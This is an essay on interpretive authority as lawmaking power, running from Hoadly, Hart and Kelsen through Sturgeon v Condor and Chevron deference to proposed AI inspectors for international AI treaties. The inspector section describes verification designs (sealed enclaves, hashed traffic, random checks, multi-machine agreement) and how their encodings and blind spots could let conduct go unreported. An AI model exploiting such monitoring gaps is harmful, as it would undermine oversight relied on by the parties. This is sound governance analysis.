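# Interpretive authority as lawmaking power, from agencies and treaties to AI inspectors

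## What does an AI inspector have to decide before it can report a violation?

Interpretive authority is the power to decide what a rule means in a way that affects others. Courts hold it, as do government agencies, arbitrators and international inspectorates to varying degrees. Whoever holds it can change what a rule requires without changing its words, and lawyers have long disputed how far it differs from the power to make rules. Proposals to have AI systems check whether states keep their agreements raise this dispute in a new setting, because such a system must work from an interpretation of the agreement, and somebody has to supply it.

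### Applying, interpreting and amending

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. Legislatures mostly leave it to agencies, which are public bodies with a defined task, to carry out statutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, writes detailed regulations under the statutes on air and water, issues permits and takes action against polluters. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. No legislature has authority over the parties to a treaty, and a court or inspection body can usually judge their conduct only if they have agreed to let it.

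Suppose a statute bans landing sea bass shorter than 35 centimetres. An officer who measures a fish at 31 centimetres and finds it too short is applying the rule. An officer who must first decide whether length runs to the tip of the tail or only to the fork is interpreting it. A legislature that changes 35 to 30 is amending it. Landing a bass that measures 36 centimetres to the tip and 34 to the fork is a boundary case, meaning conduct that breaks the rule on one reasonable reading and complies on another. If the fisheries office switches from tip to fork, landing that fish becomes an offence even though the statute has not changed.

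A formal amendment to a treaty follows the procedure set by the treaty itself or by the law of treaties, which normally requires the parties' consent and often a domestic vote. A de facto amendment changes what is enforced in practice without following that procedure. Most interpretation is neither. Someone has to decide where a fish ends, for example, and nobody would call the first such decision an amendment. Interpretation is harder to tell apart from amendment when a reading changes after people have relied on it, or when a party would have refused to sign the treaty if it had known how it would first be read.

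### An inspector that discloses only breaches

An AI inspector is an AI system that examines the parties' activities and discloses only breaches of agreed rules. It is still a proposal, but researchers have built working parts of it.

Worry about catastrophic risks to humanity put AI at the top of the agenda for the autumn 2026 meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two sides then agreed to a dialogue and a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and to keep humans involved in major military decisions (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Both commitments already contain terms that need interpretation. Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using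 the channel, and Udinmwen reported that neither government has explained how the military commitment will work.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, that a state may refuse to limit what it builds if it cannot trust its rival to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of agreements on such limits depends on whether each side can tell that the other complies. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) holds that self-reporting by developers is no substitute for outside oversight.

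Outside oversight, however, lets a rival see things worth stealing: a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the code and data behind them, and customers' conversations. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, each added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while efforts to limit that exposure leave doubt.

Nuclear arms control produced a partial solution to the problem of inspecting a warhead without revealing its secret design. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system called CIVET. It analyses radiation readings from a warhead with software that both sides developed, and shows inspectors only a "go" or a "no-go". An AI inspector would extend this idea to questions of meaning, such as what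 a piece of code is for.

The designs differ in who commissions the inspector. In *defense favoured coordination design sketches*, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and specify its questions. The auditor reads one side's records and reports to both, and its servers then delete the data. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), the parties agree in advance on the model, the prompt (the written instructions it receives), what may go in and what may come out.

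*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype in which a language model searches the inspected party's files from inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that outsiders can neither read nor alter unnoticed. The model can answer each question only with true, false, unsure or error. Each answer reveals at most two bits of information, so a budget of 40 questions caps the leak at about 80 bits per session, far too little to reconstruct an AI model under inspection. Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, checking five properties of each, such as whether the code implemented what the paper described. Checking code from willing researchers is a less demanding test than inspecting a hostile state, but it does show that an inspector can return a verdict on a loosely worded question without handing over the files.

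### From clause to verdict

Take an invented agreement. Two states sign a text with one operative clause:

> Neither party shall carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations.

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion of them. Training adjusts a model's weights until the model performs well. The text does not define "training run".

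The clause resembles a real proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upward. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, about four times the proposed limit.

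Before an inspector can enforce the invented clause, somebody has to produce its encoding, which is everything that turns the words into verdicts. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the general task as making governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims". Producing the encoding takes several steps, and each settles something the two governments left open.

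**Choosing definitions.** An AI inspector has to decide what counts as one training run. Developers usually pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then shape it for particular uses through further rounds of training, including fine-tuning. The inspector needs a rule for whether these stages are one run or several, and for whether a company that trains last year's model further must count last year's work as part of the new run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concentrate on pre-training because its size is sometimes a proxy for risk, but they accept that later agreements may have to cover post-training or inference, the everyday use of a finished model. They also warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. An inspector programmed to treat each building as the unit would find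 many small runs there, rather than the single large run it would find by following the model.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose" AI models, so the EU has had to decide which models that term covers. The term refers to breadth of use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives an indicative test, which a model meets if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows for exceptions to this test, but a program applying it could make them only if its programmers had written them in.

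**Choosing the evidence.** An inspector can find breaches only in the data it receives, such as developers' declarations, power readings, chip logs or recorded network traffic. Cankaya proposes devices that record the traffic entering and leaving the inspected state's groups of AI chips and send the other state only hashes, short fingerprints that don't reveal the data but would expose any later change to them. The other state later picks hashes at random, and the inspected state must feed the matching data into a sealed facility for examination.

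Random checks build in a tolerance for rare faults. If a share *p* of the records is faulty and every check is reliable, the chance that *n* checks catch at least one fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of catching a fault if one record in a hundred is faulty, but only a 26% chance if one in a thousand is. Whoever chooses the number of checks sets this tolerance, since the clause does not. Whoever decides which sites get recording devices further limits what conduct can ever count as a breach. Baker and colleagues accordingly separate checking the uses of computing power that a state declares from looking for uses it has hidden.

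**Setting a counting rule.** An inspector has to decide what counts toward "more than 10^26 operations," even though this sounds like the one precise part of the clause. Failed attempts and small experiments made to plan the main run also use operations, which the inspector could include or leave out. Engineers often have chips repeat calculations to save memory, and the inspector could count a repeated calculation once or twice. An inspector that works from hours of chip use instead of a direct count must also assume how close to full speed the chips ran.

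The European Commission (2025) gave training compute a separate annex in its guidelines on general-purpose models. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must count the computing that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Including synthetic data is a decision that looks like arithmetic. Writing training text doesn't itself update any parameters. There are sensible reasons to count that computing, since the new model benefits from it, but a reader could as easily have taken "directly" to exclude it.

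**Writing code or a prompt.** If the earlier choices are exact, a programmer can turn them into ordinary code. Cankaya's example is checking whether a model is on an approved list. Deciding whether a model's outputs point to a forbidden use takes judgement, so the designs use a language model with a prompt for that. Cankaya cites one demonstration in which Anthropic's model Claude used power, memory and temperature data from chips to judge whether they were training a model or only running one. The invented clause depends entirely on that distinction.

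When a rule is written as a prompt, its meaning depends partly on the trained behaviour of the model that reads it. Shumailov and colleagues concede that human language is often too imprecise to map the desired task onto an exact mathematical function. It therefore matters who picks the model and who words the questions. In Rowstron's prototype, the party demanding the check breaks a broad requirement into yes-or-no questions, and the inspected party supplies the access key for the outside model it wants the auditor to use. This is tolerable in a prototype, but between rival states it would let each side influence what the rule means, at different points and perhaps without either noticing.

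Cryptography cannot prove that an inspector's code reflects a correct reading of the treaty. An explainer in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes techniques that let one state run code on its private data while the other can be certain that the correct code ran on the correct data. "Correct" code here means the code the parties chose, even if it rests on a wrong reading of the treaty.

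**Returning a verdict.** Rowstron's auditor may answer "unsure", but an inspector that discloses only breaches must either report a doubtful case or stay silent, and its designers must decide which. Cankaya's draft proposes running the evaluation on at least three separate machines, one that each state trusts and one that a third party trusts, and releasing nothing until their results match. A disagreement would set off an investigation. This guards well against tampering but less well against a mistaken definition, because three untampered machines that use the same wrong definition will agree every time. Cankaya also acknowledges that a technical mismatch does not reveal its own cause, which could be cheating, a stray cosmic ray, or software that misjudged an edge case. Treating every mismatch as a breach would soon wreck the agreement, while excusing them all would weaken the deterrent.

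### The puzzle

If the inspector reports a breach, the accused state can object that fine-tuning was never part of a "training run", and the two governments then find out that they disagree. If the inspector instead places a boundary case below the limit, it reports nothing, and the other state does not learn that the case arose or how the encoding resolved it. In Rowstron's design, the inspector's full reasoning goes into a file that only the inspected party can open. The party that asked the question never sees that reasoning, so only the inspected party could gradually learn how the inspector reads the clause.

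The inspector's interpretation of a rule can also change. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to re-examine old records with newer software, so that cheaters cannot know which tricks a future program will catch. The same update could also change a definition and apply it to conduct that predates the change. Raising the limit from 10^26 to 10^27 would take a negotiation, but an engineer might be able to change what counts toward the 10^26 limit in an afternoon.

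Both governments might accept the inspector, receive no reports of violations for years, and believe they are living under the clause they signed, even though the encoding allows conduct that one of them thought the clause prohibited. Encoding the clause may have amounted to applying it, interpreting it or amending it, and its wording would be the same in all three cases. One could argue that the parties approved the inspector's reading when they approved the inspector. The strength of that argument depends on what they knew about the encoding at the time, and on whether accepting a machine amounts to agreeing with every choice built into it.

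## Why might the interpreter of a rule be its real author?

Benjamin Hoadly, Bishop of Bangor, argued that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is "truly the Law-giver, to all Intents and Purposes", rather than the person who first wrote or spoke it. He made this argument in *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ*, a sermon he preached before King George I on 31 March 1717.

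Hoadly's target was the clergy. He began with words whose meaning had changed. "Religion," he said, had once meant virtue and charity but had come to mean exactness about times, places and ceremonies. He argued that if Christ had left behind a group of men with the final say on what his laws meant, the church would be their kingdom rather than his. He added that they would rule even if their readings happened to be right, because nobody would step in when they were wrong.

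Hoadly's claim applies only to interpreters with "absolute" authority. He accepted that states must sometimes let people who did not make the laws interpret them. He thought this harmless because human legislators can see what interpreters do and take the job back, so they remain the real lawgivers. Christ, as Hoadly saw it, had never intervened since first giving his law. On this argument, an interpreter replaces the lawmaker only where the lawmaker cannot see the interpretations or will not correct them. The clergyman William Law, in *Defence of Church Principles*, his replies to Hoadly from 1717–19, objected that parents, masters and princes all have authority that is not absolute. That objection does not refute Hoadly's claim, which is conditional, but anyone who relies on the claim has to show that a given interpreter is beyond correction.

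In *A Realist Conception of Law*, the American jurist John Chipman Gray quoted Hoadly's sentence without its qualification and extended the claim to courts. He held that a state's law consists of the rules its courts lay down, and that statutes are one of the sources from which judges draw those rules. He imagined a reservoir that bursts and floods a neighbour's land in a state with no statute, precedent or custom on who must pay. The court has to decide for one side, and Gray found it absurd to say that the court discovers a law that already existed. He also contrasted judges with Newton, since the earth would have kept to its orbit even if Newton had miscalculated it, whereas people must obey a court's rule even if the court reasoned badly.

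The reservoir example is persuasive because the court had no text to interpret. It proves less about the 35-centimetre minimum for sea bass, because a court that allowed a 20-centimetre fish would be departing from a written rule.

### A power once reserved for lawmakers

One way to keep interpreters from displacing lawmakers is to let only the lawmakers interpret, which is called authentic interpretation. In *Authentic interpretation*, the Oxford legal philosopher Timothy Endicott (2020) traces this "largely forgotten strand" of legal thought from the Roman emperors to Jeremy Bentham. In 529 Justinian ordered judges to send obscure points to the emperor, who alone could make laws and interpret them. Under a thirteenth-century English treatise attributed to Henry de Bracton, judges were to wait for the king's interpretation whenever his words could have two meanings. Thomas Hobbes, writing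 around the time of the English Civil War, warned that a clever interpreter could give a law a meaning contrary to the sovereign's and so become the legislator. Hoadly said much the same two generations later.

Prussia's code of 1794 turned the idea into a procedure. A judge who doubted the meaning of a provision had to ask a law commission, without naming the parties to the case, presumably to keep the commission from picking a winner. The procedure still made litigants wait, and it depended on a lawmaker who could answer. Bracton's treatise had already let judges interpret wills because, as Endicott explains, it is too late to ask the author once a will takes effect.

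In England, by contrast, judges won the power to interpret Acts of Parliament. The judge Sir Edward Coke claimed it for his colleagues in 1611, and his view prevailed after the Civil War and the revolution of 1688. James I had warned that if judges alone could interpret the laws, they would easily turn them into shipmen's hose, the baggy sailors' breeches that fitted anybody.

Endicott thinks independent courts are generally the better arrangement, one reason being that people who expect an outsider to read their contract have reason to write it clearly. He still sees sense in the older rule for agreements. Two people who agree on what their contract means need no judge, and need not even ask whether they have interpreted it or amended it. States can do the same for a treaty by joint interpretation. When the parties cannot agree, authentic interpretation fails, and someone who did not write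 the rule has to decide.

### Kelsen's frame and Hart's scorer

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held, in *Pure Theory of Law* (1934, much revised in 1960), that a rule always leaves something for whoever applies it to decide. A norm, meaning a binding requirement, cannot settle every detail of its own application. If one official orders another to arrest somebody, the second must still choose when, where and how. Kelsen therefore described a norm as a frame that encloses several lawful possibilities. For the sea bass statute, measuring to the tip of the tail and measuring to the fork both fall inside the frame. Legal scholars can identify the possibilities inside the frame, but on Kelsen's view they cannot show that one of them is correct. The authorised official picks one by an act of will, and that choice makes new law, much as a legislature makes law within the limits of a constitution.

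Kelsen used "authentic" more broadly than the tradition did, applying it to any such binding reading, whoever gave it. In the 1960 edition he also accepted that an authorised body could create a norm wholly outside the frame. Once nobody can challenge that decision, it is law like any other. The frame therefore limits a final court very little, and Kelsen's authorised interpreter begins to resemble Hoadly's.

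The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart offered a reply in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a game. Players can keep score without an official by applying the scoring rule themselves. Appointing a scorer whose rulings are final settles their disputes but does not change the rule. The scorer has a duty to apply it and can apply it wrongly, even though the wrong score stands. If the rule were "the score is whatever the scorer says it is", they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". Players of that game could try to predict a ruling, but they would have no standard for calling one mistaken.

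Hart granted that every rule has doubtful edges where the scorer must choose. He and Kelsen would agree about the tip and the fork. But Hart held that a rule also has a settled core, where everyone can see what it requires. If the ball plainly crossed the line and the scorer denies the goal, the result stands because the scorer's decision is final, but the decision is still wrong.

### When nobody can correct the scorer

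Hart's reply holds after a single bad ruling, since the players know the rule and saw the ball. It also holds when there is no higher court. James Grant's *Unconstitutional Interpretation* (2018) examines a 2015 British case about letters from Prince Charles to government ministers. A tribunal ordered their release, and the Attorney General used a statutory veto to stop it. In the Supreme Court, three of the seven judges read the veto so narrowly that the Attorney General could not use it merely because he disagreed with the tribunal. Two others also ruled against the veto, for different reasons, and the two dissenters replied that the narrow reading rewrote the veto section. No court could overturn the decision, but the dissenters and later critics could point to the words they thought the judges had ignored, and Parliament could still legislate again. Grant finds decent arguments on both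 sides, because the section did not specifically mention overriding a judicial decision.

A long run of bad rulings is harder for Hart to account for. He conceded that if a scorer keeps departing from the rule and the players keep accepting the results, the game has changed. His wider theory has a similar implication for law. As Grant explains it, a legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", the criteria officials use to identify valid law, and this rule exists only because officials follow it. If all of them adopt aberrant readings for long enough, no practice remains that would make those readings aberrant. Hart wrote that "all that succeeds is success" when a court settles an open question about those criteria and other officials accept its answer.

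The reply also assumes that somebody other than the scorer can see the play. Suppose nobody else can, and the scorer announces only fouls. Players who hear nothing cannot tell whether the match was clean or the scorer has decided that a certain kind of contact no longer counts. That decision could still be wrong, but nobody else would know. An AI inspector would create the same problem, because others would see only the violations it reported and not the evidence it examined.

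So Hart was right that finality alone does not make an interpreter the author of a rule. Hoadly's account better explains what happens when the people who made the rule cannot see how somebody is applying it. His test is whether they can watch and intervene, and Hart's scorer also needs them to be able to do both in order to remain a scorer.

### Three hours in Sturgeon v Condor

Most courts fall between the honest scorer and Hoadly's absolute interpreter. *Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation* describes their work as both finding out what earlier lawmakers laid down and giving a judgment that itself helps determine the law. A dispute about late aircraft shows how hard it can be to separate the two.

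Under Regulation 261/2004, an EU law on air travel, passengers whose flight an airline cancels can receive fixed compensation of €250, €400 or €600, depending on distance. For delays, the legislature provided meals, telephone calls, a hotel room if the flight leaves the next day, and the option of a refund after five hours, but no right to compensation. The Sturgeon family reached Frankfurt from Toronto about 25 hours late in July 2005 and claimed €600 each from the airline Condor. The departures board had shown the flight as cancelled, but Condor replied that it was only delayed.

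In *Sturgeon & Ors* (2009), better known as *Sturgeon v Condor*, the Court of Justice agreed with the airlines that a late flight is not "cancelled", however long the delay, if the airline operates it according to the original plan. The judges also acknowledged that the legislation did not expressly give delayed passengers compensation, but held that they could claim it if they arrived three hours or more late.

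The regulation contained no three-hour threshold for compensating delayed passengers. The judges built it from an exception for airlines that cancel a flight less than seven days ahead and offer another. These airlines owe no compensation if the replacement leaves no more than one hour early and arrives less than two hours late. Together these limits allow a loss of less than three hours, so every re-routed passenger who loses three hours or more has a right to compensation. The Court gave delayed passengers the same right for the same loss of time.

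The sum is correct, but it does not show that the threshold had to be three hours. If a replacement flight leaves on time and arrives two and a half hours late, the airline must pay because it missed the arrival condition. A passenger on a delayed flight who arrives equally late gets nothing. All re-routed passengers qualify once they lose three hours, but some qualify sooner. The legislature had also used delays of two, three and four hours, depending on distance, as the thresholds for offering meals, so anyone writing the missing rule had several numbers to choose from.

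Eleanor Sharpston, the Advocate General who gave the Court an independent opinion in the case, had raised this problem before the judges ruled. Agence Europe's *Light shone on differences between “delayed” and “cancelled” flights* (2009) reported her view that setting a time limit was a matter for legislation. As Endicott recounts, she accepted that a delay can hurt passengers as much as a cancellation, but she thought that a judge who set the limit would be usurping legislative power. The judges set one without discussing her point.

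Endicott concludes that the judges amended the regulation. He argues that equal treatment can guide how a body uses a power it already has, but cannot give it the power to rewrite legislation. He also sees a purpose in the distinction they removed, since it gave airlines a reason to fly late instead of cancelling. He thinks the judges sincerely believed they were interpreting, which is perhaps more troubling than pretence, because sincerity would then be no safeguard.

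The Court's best defence starts from a passage in the regulation's preamble that treats long delays as excusable in "extraordinary circumstances". In the articles that follow, such circumstances excuse an airline only from paying compensation, which makes little sense for long delays unless airlines otherwise owed compensation for them. EU judges must also read a regulation, as far as possible, in a way that keeps it valid, and the principle of equal treatment ranks above any regulation. Two passengers who lost the same day could receive €600 or nothing depending on how the airline had arranged its aircraft, and the judges found no objective ground for the difference.

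The judges' alternatives were also unattractive. Mondaq's *Opinion of Advocate General, Sturgeon v Condor Flugdienst GmbH* reported that Sharpston's opinion threatened the legal validity of the distinction between delay and cancellation. Striking it down might have left passengers on cancelled flights without compensation until the legislature acted. The ruling the judges gave was easier to defend, because they could say that they had borrowed a figure from the legislature's own text and kept the airlines' excuse for extraordinary circumstances.

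Some of the disagreement is about the purpose of interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* distinguishes finding a text's linguistic meaning from finding what a provision contributes to the law. The linguistic meaning of the articles on cancellation and delay gives the Court little support. There is a serious argument for paying delayed passengers if the aim is instead to find what the regulation contributes to a legal order that already requires equal treatment. But equal treatment requires only that there be some threshold, so anyone making this argument must still explain why it should be three hours.

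The judges also could not easily claim that they had no choice. *Clarifying, Creating, and Changing Meaning in Constitutional Interpretation* defends judges who add meaning to an indeterminate text, since they cannot send the parties away without an answer. In *Sturgeon*, the judges could have answered that the regulation gave delayed passengers only care and refunds. The right to compensation is defensible as interpretation, but the choice of a three-hour threshold looks like small-scale lawmaking.

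Airlines tried to overturn the ruling and lost. In *TUI Travel plc v Civil Aviation Authority* (2012), the Court of Justice's Grand Chamber, a larger panel, confirmed the three-hour rule. The European Law Blog's *CJEU confirms Sturgeon* (2012) remarked that the original ruling had raised eyebrows, partly because no provision expressly grants the right to compensation for delay. An airline manager who read only the regulation's articles would still have concluded that delayed passengers were owed nothing.

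### Four factors in an interpreter's power

An interpreter's lawmaking power depends on how much latitude the text leaves, whether the ruling is final, how generally it applies and how hard it is to reverse. These four factors summarise the arguments above, and courts do not apply them as a test.

Latitude is the range of readings that a rule leaves open. A minimum length of 35 centimetres leaves few, while a duty to take "reasonable care" leaves many. Latitude depends as much on the methods the interpreter may use as on the rule's words. Judges who may appeal to purpose and equal treatment, as in *Sturgeon*, have more latitude than judges who must keep to the wording.

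An interpreter's ruling is final if no other interpreter can set it aside. Hart's scorer has the final say for the length of a match, but a fisheries officer doesn't if the owner of the fish can appeal to a court. Finality can also be partial. Under Chevron deference, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even when they would have read it differently.

A ruling is general if it settles later cases as well as the current one. Endicott cites an account of an older continental doctrine under which a judge's reading of a statute bound nobody in later cases, not even the same judge. Only the lawmaker could give a reading that bound everyone. A judge under that doctrine could wrong a litigant but could not rewrite the statute. The three-hour rule, by contrast, applied to every delayed flight that the regulation covered.

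An interpreter's power depends partly on how hard it is for lawmakers to undo a reading they dislike. Hoadly assumed that human legislators can and will step in, but they often have to agree among themselves first. Changing an EU regulation takes a proposal from the European Commission and the consent of both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Suppose that Parliament would like compensation to start after two hours and the Council after five. Once the Court has chosen three, Parliament will refuse any increase and the Council any reduction. Four hours would have been equally safe from reversal, so the judges' preference prevails within that range, and the lawmakers' silence is no evidence that they approve. The interpreter of a treaty that the parties can amend only unanimously has the same protection, because any state that gains from a reading can block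 an amendment.

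## How much power did American agencies gain from deference by the courts?

Congress can undo an agency's reading of a statute by passing another statute, but that takes both houses and the President's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. A President has little reason to sign a bill that overturns a reading the administration's own appointees adopted. The courts are the other check on agencies, but Chevron deference weakened that check from 1984, when the Supreme Court decided *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*, until 2024, when the Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

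### Boilers, plants and bubbles

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to deal with states that had missed the national air quality standards. These states had to require permits for "new or modified major stationary sources" of pollution. Among other strict conditions for a permit, the new equipment had to reach the lowest emission rate achievable for its type, and cuts elsewhere in the region generally had to offset the pollution it added.

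Companies therefore cared about what counted as one source. Suppose a refinery installs a boiler that adds 150 tons of pollution a year and shuts down older equipment that emitted 160. The refinery needs a permit if the boiler counts as a source, but not if only the whole refinery does, because its total emissions have fallen. Regulators called the whole-plant approach the "bubble", because it treats a plant as though a single dome covered all its chimneys. An older definition elsewhere in the Act defined a source as any "building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits pollutants, which could describe the boiler or the refinery.

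The Environmental Protection Agency changed its mind several times. In 1974 it used a plantwide definition for metal smelters under a different part of the Act. In 1979 it proposed letting states use the bubble if their clean-up plans were good enough. In August 1980 it adopted a dual definition under which both the plant and each of its components counted, so a significant increase from one boiler required a permit even if cuts elsewhere in the plant cancelled it out. Ronald Reagan's administration took office the next year and began reviewing regulatory burdens. In October 1981 the agency let states count the plant alone, although Congress had not changed the words "stationary source" in the meantime.

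The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the 1981 rule with two other organisations. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many disputes over regulations, agreed with them. It found no answer in the Act's text or history, so it looked to the purpose of the programmes and concluded that the bubble suited those meant to keep clean air clean, but not one meant to clean up dirty air. The six Supreme Court justices who took part unanimously reversed that decision. They thought the appeals judges had concluded that Congress had no intention about the bubble and had then supplied one themselves.

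The justices set out two steps. A court first asks, using the ordinary tools of interpretation, whether Congress "has directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If it has, the court and the agency must both follow Congress. If the statute is silent or ambiguous on the point, the court then asks only whether the agency's reading is permissible. The judges need not think it the best reading, or the one they would have reached on their own.

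Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, reasoned that filling a gap in a statute requires a policy choice. The agency had expertise in air pollution and answered to an elected President, while judges answered to no voters. Stevens did not hold the agency's changes of position against it, because he thought a regulator should keep reconsidering whether its policy is wise.

Chevron gave agencies much of the final say that courts would otherwise have had. Judges still decided how much latitude the statute left, but within it the agency's choice prevailed over theirs. A choice made by regulation applied to every plant in the country. The agency could also reverse its own reading far more easily than Congress could.

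The Court later justified this arrangement by presuming that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute that an agency will carry out, it means the agency to resolve it. Such an unstated grant of power is called an implied delegation. The Court gradually withheld deference where the presumption looked implausible. After *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001), deference mostly covered readings that an agency had adopted through a formal hearing or through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a draft and considers the public's responses. Agencies got no deference on statutes that they did not administer, or on questions of great economic and political significance.

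### When a court had already ruled

In *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005), a case about broadband, the Supreme Court decided what should happen if a court interpreted a statute before the agency did. *Chevron* had left that question open. The Federal Communications Commission has much more power over a "telecommunications service" than over an "information service". In 2000 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that cable internet access included a telecommunications service. Two years later the Commission classified it as an information service only. The Ninth Circuit followed its own precedent and rejected the Commission's reading.

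The Supreme Court held that the Ninth Circuit should have deferred. An earlier judicial reading would bind the agency only if the court had found the statute unambiguous. If the judges had picked the better of two reasonable readings, the agency could pick the other. Justice Antonin Scalia protested that this let executive officials reverse judges. Justice Clarence Thomas, who would vote to overrule Chevron nineteen years later, replied for the majority that the agency's choice of a different reading did not mean the first court had been wrong. He considered the agency the statute's authoritative interpreter, within the limits of reason, and held that a court ruling first had only interpreted the statute in the agency's place.

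### Agencies as readers of their own rules

Agencies also interpret regulations they wrote themselves. In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), police officers in St. Louis claimed overtime pay under a Labor Department regulation. The Secretary of Labor explained what the regulation meant in a brief that the Supreme Court had requested, and the justices accepted the explanation. Under Auer deference, which goes back to a 1945 case about wartime price controls, a court follows an agency's reading of its own regulation unless the reading is plainly wrong or inconsistent with the text.

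The legal scholar John Manning had attacked this rule a year earlier, in *Constitutional Structure and Judicial Deference to Agency Interpretations of Agency Rules* (1996). He compared it with Chevron, under which Congress gives power to someone else when it writes a vague statute, and so has a reason to be clear if it cares about the result. An agency that writes a vague regulation keeps that power for itself. It can avoid a fight over details during the public consultation and decide them later, knowing that courts will defer to its reading. For example, a fisheries office could require that landed bass be "of adequate size" and decide what that meant after the boats had docked. Manning wanted courts to give such readings only as much weight as their reasoning justified.

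Manning's argument is about incentives, and it does not prove that officials act on them. When the Supreme Court reconsidered Auer in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in the main opinion that nobody had produced real evidence of agencies writing vaguely to win deference later. She also thought agencies had good reasons to be clear, because clear rules are easier to comply with. Some evidence suggests that officials think about deference when they write. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* (2024) cites a survey in which over 80% of agency rule drafters agreed, at least somewhat, that Chevron made them more willing to interpret their authority aggressively. But that finding concerns how boldly they read statutes, while Manning's claim is about how vaguely they write regulations.

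Kisor kept Auer deference but narrowed it. Judges must first exhaust the ordinary tools of interpretation, and they may defer only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must fall within the range the ambiguity allows. It must also be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect considered judgment, which rules out arguments invented for a lawsuit and readings that take people by surprise. These limits reduce an agency's incentive to write vague regulations but don't remove it, because the agency can still decide what a regulation means when judges can't resolve the ambiguity themselves.

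### How often agencies won

Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, tried to find out how much difference deference made in the appeals courts. They read and coded 1,330 opinions from 2003 to 2013. Some of these opinions applied Chevron, while others used the weaker standard of *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), under which an agency's view counts for as much as its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency deserve. In a third group the judges gave the agency no deference at all, which lawyers call de novo review. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, gives the results:

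| Standard the court applied | What the judges asked | Agency win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chevron | Is the agency's reading reasonable? | 77.3% |
| Skidmore | How persuasive is the agency's reading? | 56.0% |
| De novo | What is the right reading? | 38.5% |

Agencies won 77% of the time under Chevron, twice as often as under de novo review. Deference may not have caused the whole difference of 39 percentage points, because judges chose which standard to apply. After *Mead* they applied Chevron mainly to readings that had been through a formal procedure, which were probably better prepared. Judges who already agreed with the agency also had no reason not to cite Chevron. But the effect of deference could also be larger than the gap. If the rule drafters in the survey took bigger risks when they expected deference, agencies achieved that win rate with bolder readings than they would otherwise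 have tried. The win rates therefore cannot show how many readings would have failed without deference.

The step at which a case ended mattered even more than the choice of standard. Agencies won 93.8% of the cases that reached step two, where the court had found the statute ambiguous, according to the Federalist Society's *Chevron Deference in the Circuit Courts*. When judges stopped at step one because they thought the statute clear, agencies won about 39%, which is essentially the rate under de novo review, according to another Jotwell review. For these figures to average 77.3%, roughly 70% of the Chevron cases must have reached step two.

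Courts also differed in how they used the doctrine. The D.C. Circuit applied Chevron in 88.9% of its administrative cases and the Sixth Circuit in 60.7%. When courts applied it, agencies won 83% of cases in the First Circuit and 66% in the Ninth. Barnett and Walker suggest there may have been two doctrines, a "Chevron Regular" that mattered in the appeals courts and a "Chevron Supreme" that had little effect on outcomes in the Supreme Court.

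Deference was weakening before it ended. The Supreme Court last deferred to an agency under Chevron in 2016. *The Justice Department's Two Faces on the Chevron Two-Step* cites a later count by Isaiah McKinney of the Cato Institute, which found that 59.2% of Chevron cases in the appeals courts over three years reached step two.

### How often agencies changed their minds

Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, complained in 2016 that under Chevron people had to stay alert for an agency reversing its view "180 degrees" when the politics changed. He developed the point on the Supreme Court, where he called the result "regulatory whiplash". In his best example, the Federal Communications Commission reversed itself four times in about fifteen years on whether broadband providers sold an information service or a telecommunications service, and the reversals followed changes of President.

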